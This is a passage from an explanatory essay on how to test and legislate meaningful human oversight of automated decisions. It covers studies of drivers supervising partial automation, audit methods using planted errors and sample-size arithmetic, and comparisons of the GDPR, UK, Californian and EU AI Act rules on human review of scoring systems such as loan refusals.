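| Compatible representations | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Whether users can predict what the machine will do next | Partly |
| Sustained attention | Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues | Catch rate late in a long, quiet shift | Partly |
| Willingness to do the job | Sterz and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues | Incentives, conflicts of interest, and overrides that cost the reviewer something | Poorly |
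| Awareness of responsibility | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, Calvert | Records linking outcomes to decisions, and interviews | Well for the records, poorly for the awareness |
| Correction of known faults | Calvert, Gaube and colleagues | Changes made after earlier errors | Well |

Most of the conditions that nobody yet knows how to measure are states of mind. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that there is no agreed standard for showing that overseers understand a system's limits or remain aware of automation bias. Someone can pass a quiz about automation bias and still follow a wrong output. Intentions are even harder to measure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers may be unable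 to stop people with conflicting interests. Even a sensible measure can backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring overseers to justify each override may make them more careful or discourage them from overriding at all.

The sets also differ in whether they define control by conditions or by results. A knowledgeable, attentive and well-meaning reviewer might still introduce more errors than they correct. Control should be judged by results if the reviewer is there for safety, but if the purpose is to have someone who can fairly be held responsible for harm, the conditions matter in their own right, because good results may be luck.

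### Feeling in control and being in control

Asking drivers is the easiest way to study control over a car. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 103 Tesla owners, 99 of which remained after quality checks. The owners were trying a test version of "Full Self-Driving", software that drivers must constantly supervise. A program searched the transcripts for passages where words such as "brake" appeared close to words such as "safe" or "trust". The researchers read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which was their measure of tracking.

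Drivers described feeling unsafe in 37 passages, and in all of them the car had failed to do what they wanted. They described feeling safe in 54 passages, but in 13 of those the car had also failed to do what they wanted. So feeling unsafe was a good sign that tracking had failed, but feeling safe was a weaker sign that it had succeeded.

In some of these 13 passages, the driver had a good reason to feel safe. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking. The car alone wasn't tracking this driver's reasons, but the car and driver together may have been. Other drivers assumed the car knew better than they did, for example when it moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be.

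The interviews are seriously limited as a test of control because the researchers learned what the car had done only from the drivers. They couldn't count failures that drivers never noticed, which are the most dangerous ones. The owners were also volunteers recruited through social media, and the word search missed anyone who described the same events in different words. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data recorded by the cars.

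In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured what drivers did and what they felt. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated drives, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

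In half of these drives, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other half, the software let go when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, and took over again after the driver relaxed. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with statements about control, mutual understanding and responsibility. The researchers had derived these statements from three of the four properties, leaving out the moral operating domain because it was the same in every drive.

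When drivers shared the steering with the software, they reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. But the data confirmed only one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between drivers' behaviour and their feelings. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions were associated with feeling more in control.

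With 15 predictions and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The link with opposing forces remains significant after correcting for this, but the link with slow reactions doesn't, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed real links.

The software followed a prerecorded path and couldn't adapt to drivers, so those who felt it understood them were responding to how the steering felt. Participants also felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they had to intervene. A company could therefore improve its ratings with softer steering and a stern briefing, without giving drivers any more control. George and colleagues warn that people may feel in control even when their ability or authority is limited.

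The simulator is not a good guide to months of ordinary driving. Participants knew that the software might fail, it failed on every automated drive, they couldn't brake, and they drove for only about 14 minutes in the main experiment.

Operators' feelings can still be informative. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. People may notice when they have no control at all, so an auditor should investigate when operators say they feel powerless, but shouldn't pass a system just because they feel in charge.

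### How to run an audit

Langer and colleagues compare checklists with empirical tests as ways of checking oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that there is a stop button and that the overseer has had training. In an empirical test, the auditor watches whether overseers detect errors, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one may approve oversight that doesn't work. Empirical tests require specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests where its results are unclear. However, a checklist is much better for failing a system than for passing one. An auditor can fail a system that has no way to be stopped without running an experiment, but confirming that a stop button exists doesn't show that overseers will press it when necessary.

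The auditor should first write down what the person is there for and what result would count as a pass. Otherwise, as Langer and colleagues warn, an organization can afterwards justify almost any arrangement as the best possible. The audit itself has four parts:

1. Plant known errors. The auditor mixes cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, some with a wrong machine output and many more with a correct one, and measures the catch rate and the false override rate. The auditor must remove these cases before the decisions take effect.
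2. Rehearse a stop. The auditor simulates a fault without warning the shift, and measures the time from its start until the system is safe. This includes the time people need to notice the fault and get permission. The rehearsal should also take place when the most experienced person is away.
3. Ask reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions, including the ones where they agreed with the machine. A good explanation mentions evidence from the case and says what would have changed the reviewer's mind.
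4. Trace one past outcome to a person who could have changed it. The auditor should choose the case, since the organization may offer one that it handled well.

The woman who lost her unemployment benefit had missed three appointments while in hospital. The reviewer approved the decision without seeing her hospital records, which the developers had left out of the system because a manager wanted it to be simpler. If the manager knew what this could do to people in hospital and knew they were responsible for the choice, the trace succeeds, even though the outcome was bad. If the manager thought the developers were responsible for such choices, and the developers thought the manager was, the trace fails. The auditor should then check whether anyone has since added the records.

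### A worked example

Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions in a month and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers look at all 10,000 and change 200. An auditor then rechecks the cases and finds that 50 of the changes were right.

| | Reviewers changed it | Reviewers kept it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine was wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Machine was right | 150 | 9,750 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

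The catch rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The false override rate is 150 out of 9,900, or about 1.5%. The reviewers missed 50 errors and introduced 150, so they doubled the total from 100 to 200. A manager who saw only that they had changed 200 decisions might have praised their diligence. A target for the number of overrides would probably make things worse.

The auditor needs to recheck only the 200 changes to learn whether the reviewers help, because every decision the reviewers kept would have been the same without them. Of the changes, 50 were right and 150 were wrong, so the reviewers added 100 errors overall, regardless of how many errors they missed.

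The catch rate is harder to measure because the 50 missed errors are among 9,800 unchanged decisions. An auditor who rechecked 500 of those decisions at random would expect to find only two or three errors. Planting errors helps because the auditor then knows where they are.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from roughly 73% to 98%. If the agency needs a catch rate of at least 80%, this result isn't enough to show that reviewers meet it. If they caught 270 of 300, the interval would be about 86% to 93%, which is entirely above 80%.

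Measuring the false override rate requires an even larger sample. In the worked example, a rate of 1.5% was enough to double the errors. If the auditor tested those reviewers on only 30 correct outputs, there would be a 64% chance of seeing no false overrides. With a catch rate of 50%, the reviewers would need a false override rate below about 0.5% to reduce total errors. To be 95% confident of that, the auditor would have to test them on about 600 correct outputs and see no false overrides.

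These calculations assume that the results are independent, which they are not if all 30 errors are versions of the same mistake or if one reviewer judged them all. Dividing 30 errors among ten reviewers gives some information about the group but almost none about any one reviewer.

Spreading the planted errors out makes the test more realistic. A reviewer who checks 400 cases a day from a machine with a 1% error rate sees about four real errors a day. Planting one more each day raises the rate only to 1.25%, and after six weeks the auditor has 30 results. Planting all 30 in one day would raise the rate to about 8.5% and could make the reviewer unusually suspicious.

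### How a test can mislead

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully. Management can tell them that tests happen without saying when, and the auditor can compare the time they spend on each case during the test with other weeks. If they take 70 seconds in the test and 40 normally, the catch rate in the test is probably higher than their usual rate. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted cases by an invented name or an odd layout, and then catch them without checking other cases any better.

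Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the planted errors are easy, reviewers will catch 82% of them in the test. If only 20% of the machine's real errors are easy, reviewers will catch 43% of those in ordinary work.

The machine's past errors make better test cases than invented ones, but the organization knows only about the errors that somebody found. The breast-screening software had the same problem, since it scored much better on cancers that screening had detected than on those that appeared later. The auditor should therefore include errors that came to light through appeals, accidents or a fresh check of random cases, and report the results for easy and hard errors separately.

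### When nobody knows the right answer

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong. In sentencing and child welfare, often nobody knows, and Langer and colleagues note that definitions of fairness conflict, so a system can't satisfy them all. An auditor can still plant factual mistakes, such as another person's criminal record, but this tests only whether a judge reads the file.

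An auditor can often learn more by changing the machine's recommendation and seeing how reviewers respond. For example, the auditor could take 200 closed benefit cases and show reviewers a recommendation to stop the benefit in a random half and to continue it in the rest. Suppose reviewers stop the benefit in 85% of the first group and 20% of the second. The groups are alike on average, so the recommendation must have produced most of the 65-point difference. Some influence is reasonable if the software is usually right, but an influence this large means the reviewers are mostly passing on its decisions.

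The auditor can also change the facts in a file. A reviewer who exercises judgment should decide differently when the file contains a letter from the hospital, but the same way when only the person's name changes. This tests tracking directly because it shows which reasons affect the decision.

An auditor can also have several experts decide the cases without seeing the machine's output. If they agree on 90 out of 100, the auditor can treat those 90 as having a right answer. For the other 10, the auditor can check only whether the reviewer considered the evidence and gave a defensible reason. The experts may share a prejudice, so their agreement is weaker evidence about fairness than about facts.

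Some purposes of human control can't be tested only by measuring whether decisions are correct. If a judge is there to protect defendants' dignity, the auditor should attend hearings and find out whether anything a defendant says could change the sentence. If the purpose is self-government, the auditor should check whether legislators have ever changed the system's rules and whether the system then behaved differently.

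### What to do if the control fails

Reviewers at the agency in the worked example find half the errors but make too many wrong changes, so the agency could have a second person check each override before it takes effect. Suppose this person blocks 80% of the wrong overrides and mistakenly blocks 20% of the right ones. That leaves 30 wrong overrides and 40 right ones, and the final number of errors falls from 200 to 90, slightly fewer than the 100 the machine makes alone. This takes only 200 extra checks a month. If reviewers had instead missed errors because the evidence wasn't on their screens, adding the evidence would help much more than adding a second reviewer with the same screen.

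If the control works only in some conditions, the organization can limit the system to those conditions. Reviewers might do well with employees' claims but badly with those of self-employed people, whose income varies. The agency could then keep using the software for employees' claims and have officials decide the others themselves. In the terms of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, this would shrink the operating domain to the part where people can control the system.

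When the person formally responsible for the system can't change what it does, responsibility should move to someone who can, such as the manager who sets the reviewers' workload or the company that designs the software. This is fairer to the reviewer, but it prevents harm only if the newly responsible person or company uses that power.

The organization should withdraw the system when the harm would be serious, the purpose requires human control, and no affordable redesign or narrower use provides that control. While engineers look for a solution, the system should wait for an official's decision before taking the harmful step.

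In other cases, the agency should remove its reviewers. If they are there only to reduce errors and a redesign doesn't help, the software does better without them. The agency would still need someone accountable for the software and a way for people to contest the software's decisions, and it should test both arrangements.

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test. A sensible minimum is to repeat it whenever the software, the staff or the workload changes substantially. This includes software updates that reduce the machine's errors, because a reviewer who improved decisions before the update can make them worse afterward.

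## Writing the requirement into law for civilian systems

The main European, British and Californian rules on automated decisions call for human involvement but don't settle how to prove that it works. They also don't require an agency to repeat its tests after every software update, although it can. To create duties that an inspector can check, a lawmaker has to specify which decisions the law covers, who must act, what that person must be able to do, what counts as proof, and what happens if the control fails.

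Suppose a lender's software scores loan applications and recommends refusing 10,000 of them a year. An employee opens each of those applications, sees the score and the main reasons for it, and confirms or changes the recommendation. Employees confirm 9,900 of the refusals, or 99%.

That rate suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it. If 100 of the refusals rested on mistakes, such as another person's debts in the file, and the staff changed exactly those, they did their job perfectly. If 1,000 rested on mistakes, they caught at most a tenth. A regulator needs more than the rate to judge the lender, and what else it needs depends on the law.

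### Which decisions are covered

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

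The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that word would let a lender avoid the restriction by having an employee click to confirm each automated refusal. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines from 2018. Under the guidelines, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

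In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The applicant asked how the score worked, but SCHUFA explained it only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would lack protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, wouldn't count as having made a decision.

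If the lender in the example buys its scores from an agency, a 99% confirmation rate is good evidence that the lender draws strongly on them, and the agency needs one of the three exceptions. If the lender wrote the software itself, the judgment doesn't directly apply, and the answer depends on whether its staff contribute anything to the decisions. The court's test is how much a score influences the decision, so it would also cover an excellent score that careful people rightly follow. That makes sense if the purpose is to let people contest a score, since even an excellent one is wrong about some people.

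Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. With Parliament's approval, ministers may also declare that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement, so they could either rule out token review or approve it.

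The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives more help in its AI guidance, written for the earlier law. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. A 99% agreement rate is routine agreement, so the lender would need evidence of assessment, such as notes that mention facts the score screen doesn't show.

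Failing the British test has mild consequences. Most companies no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies that automate such decisions must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The lender could therefore have staff hear appeals instead of confirming refusals.

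LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services, points out that human review in the UK both determines whether a decision is "solely automated" and is a compliance task in itself. These functions can conflict, because if the lender's reviewers count as meaningful, its applicants lose the right under these provisions to contest the refusal. An applicant can therefore be worse off with a nominal reviewer who passes the test than with no reviewer.

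The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The lender's staff would meet that standard without ever having changed a refusal.

California defines human involvement more precisely. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), involvement requires a reviewer to:

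- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's rules cover decisions to provide or deny loans, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The lender's staff see only the score and its reasons, so they probably fail the requirement to analyse other information. If they opened the full file, they would probably pass even if they agreed with the score 99% of the time, because the definition doesn't depend on how often they disagree. Many real loan applications fall outside the rules, since California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

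The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered the lender however carefully its staff worked, because it included software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency later dropped this provision. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* warns that companies will now claim a human is in control when one person signs off on hundreds of automated decisions a day. In its published response to comments, the agency said that the definition was clear enough.

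The wording is stricter than the critics fear, because someone who signs off hundreds of decisions a day can hardly analyse each file. Enforcement is the weak point, because a lender decides for itself whether its reviewers meet the requirement. If it concludes that they do, these rules don't require it to tell applicants about the software, so the people with the most reason to complain may never learn that they could.

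The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would apply from January 2027 to software that "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person confirms the decision. Within thirty days of a refusal, the company would have to explain the principal reasons, what the software did and what any human reviewer did. An applicant could then compare that account with what the staff had looked at.

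### Who must act and what they must be able to do

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose. It lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so a lender that adds a human reviewer is still covered by the Act. The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training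 and authority, and support them. In the lender's case, the software company has to supply a usable way to change a refusal, and the lender has to give its staff the time and freedom to use it.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and combining people with AI so that they do better together than either does alone. Article 14's stop button serves the first and its power to override serves the second, but the article does not require a deployer to show that its staff improve the results.

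Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, requiring that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. But a provider might comply by displaying a warning that changes nobody's behaviour. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness rather than regulate the bias itself. A stronger rule would make the provider show that people using its display still catch a stated share of planted errors. The lender could then check whether its own staff matched that share.

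The Act's rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, is easier to inspect. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. Both will accept only 4% if they judge independently, but 20% if the second always copies the first, so the benefit of a second checker depends on the two judging separately. An inspector can look for two names in the record, but also needs to know whether the second checker saw the first one's answer.

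The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm. Police have a good reason for an exception when they have seconds to respond to an attack, but if they are searching last week's recordings for a suspect, there is usually time for a second person to check the match.

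As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply to the lender. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed their start for credit assessment and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts most systems already in use on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, and would have a reason not to improve the design.

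The amendment also softened a training duty that already applies. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need not guarantee any individual's level of understanding. Article 26 will still require competent overseers once it applies, but until then the lender could meet the training duty with a short course that leaves some reviewers unable to interpret a score.

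### Proof and the consequences of failure

None of these laws requires a catch rate. Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, a company must be able to show that it complies, but it can choose how. The AI Act will require providers to produce technical documents and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and those logs might show how long staff spent on each refusal. California requires a risk assessment for significant automated decisions, but exempts businesses whose reviewers count as human involvement.

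| | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK Act of 2025 | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions that are solely automated, including scores on which others draw strongly | Listed high-risk uses, with or without a reviewer | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Significant decisions without human involvement |
| Who must act | The company that decides, and sometimes the scoring agency | Provider and deployer | The company that decides | The business using the software |
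| What a reviewer must be able to do | Consider all relevant data and change the decision, according to regulators | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Left open by the Act; the regulator expects genuine assessment | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information and change the decision |
| Proof | Whatever demonstrates compliance | Technical documents and logs | Whatever demonstrates compliance | A risk assessment, if the rules apply |
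| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | A set amount for each violation |
| The lender at 99% | Probably covered | Covered from December 2027, unless the system is older and unchanged | Probably covered, unless staff can show genuine assessment | Covered if staff see only the score; probably not if they analyse the file |

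For large companies in Europe and Britain, the higher of the two maximum fines applies. A fine may persuade the lender to improve, but it doesn't give a refused applicant a new decision. People harmed by a breach can claim compensation under the GDPR and British law, but they have to discover it first. None of the four laws automatically reopens earlier refusals when a regulator finds that the review was a sham, so people who never complained could be left out, as they were under Robodebt.

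### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress officials' freedom to ignore the software, and some require human input to be "meaningful", for example through training or explanations.

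According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's quality and at deciding when to override it. Green also argues that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing out that an official has the last word, and the vendor and the agency can blame that official when something goes wrong.

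The criticism about reviewers' ability is strong where they see only the facts the software sees, as the lender's staff do. It is weaker where they have their own information, as the child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County did. The evidence shows that a legislature shouldn't assume human oversight will work, though it doesn't show that oversight never works.

Green therefore proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for this kind of decision at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight. The official in the loop might remain, but the agency could no longer use that person's presence as its main argument for the system.

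For the lender, a financial regulator would have to stand in for the voters. It might first ask why the software is better than the lender's previous method, and then what the staff add. Part of the answer is hard to get because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could approve a small random sample of borderline refusals and see how many of those applicants repay.

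The proposal risks protecting existing practices. Recruiters and loan officers have discriminated for decades without having to submit evidence that their judgment works. If only software needs a justification, a fairer system might wait years for approval while people keep using a worse one. The agency should have to compare the new arrangement with the old, and the regulator should accept an imperfect system that is clearly better. Full public approval also seems excessive for minor uses, such as software that sorts incoming mail.

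### A hearing even without better accuracy

Defenders of a named reviewer can answer that Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve decisions. Suppose the lender refuses a woman because her file contains her former husband's debts. She needs someone with the power to change the result to listen to her and tell her the reason, even if reviewers as a group introduce as many errors as they correct. If responsibility lies only with "the institution", she may get a form letter from a department she can't call.

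This reply is convincing, but it supports giving her a reviewer she can reach after the refusal, not an employee who silently confirms it beforehand. The two arrangements can take the same amount of staff time. Spending three minutes on each of 10,000 refusals takes 500 hours. If 5% of the refused applicants appeal, the same 500 hours allow an hour for each appeal.

The lender would also need to check a sample of the refusals that nobody contests. The hearing must also be able to change the outcome. A reviewer who can correct the record of the husband's debts but must always follow the new score can remedy a factual mistake, though not an unfair rule.

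The law should then grant the hearing whether or not a person confirmed the original refusal. Under Article 22 and the British Act, however, applicants lose the right to contest a refusal if a person was meaningfully involved in it. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, even if a person reviewed them, but it doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider.

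### Duties on reviewers and duties on organizations

Placing the legal duty on the individual reviewer has some advantages. A loan applicant knows whom to ask, and a doctor or judge may take a personal duty more seriously than a company policy. But a lender's reviewers don't choose their workload, their screens or the penalty for overriding the system too often. If the law makes them answer for every wrong refusal, they become a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame for failures they had little control over.

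The organization controls those conditions, so it should carry most of the duties. The reviewer can have a narrower duty to consider the evidence, decide honestly, and report when there isn't enough time or information to do so. The law should protect people who make such reports.

Both kinds of duty are easy to satisfy on paper. A reviewer can tick a box that reads "I have considered all relevant information" hundreds of times a day. An organization can produce a policy, a completed template and a list of responsible people. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that companies often point to an organizational chart and assume it proves oversight. Banks may find this even easier, because Article 26 treats their duty to monitor a system as fulfilled if they follow existing internal governance rules.

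Green's proposal could fail in the same way. An agency might commission a study in which attentive volunteers catch obvious errors, then attach it to a long application that nobody outside the agency has time to read. This would be harder if the agency had to set the pass mark before the study and let outsiders repeat it.

A document is evidence that the control works only if it would look different when the control didn't. The results of rechecking decisions would look different, while the organizational chart would stay the same. If an inspector draws 300 of the lender's 9,900 confirmed refusals at random and finds factual mistakes in 30, the staff have probably missed about 990. Even if all 100 of their changes were right, they caught only about 9% of the mistakes.

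A lawmaker could use such evidence in a rule for lenders that covers all five points:

1. The rule applies to every refusal in which a score was a main factor, whether or not a person confirmed it.
2. The lender is responsible for the decision, and a named manager has the power to change reviewers' workload and suspend the software. Whoever supplies the score must give the lender enough information to explain and correct it.
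3. Every refused applicant can appeal to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision, who can see the full file, and who can reverse the refusal without asking permission.
4. Before using the software, and again after any major change, the lender has an independent auditor recheck a random sample of refusals and appeals against a standard set in advance. It publishes the results.
5. If the lender fails, it must fix the cause or stop using the software for those cases, and reconsider the earlier refusals that the failure affected, including those of people who never appealed.

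This would cost more than a confirmation click, and a small lender might need to share an auditor with others. It would also let the software refuse loans without human confirmation, which many current rules discourage, provided the audits and appeals work. A legislature that thinks people are owed a human decision before a refusal, whatever the error rate, would have to require one separately and give the reviewer enough time to make it.
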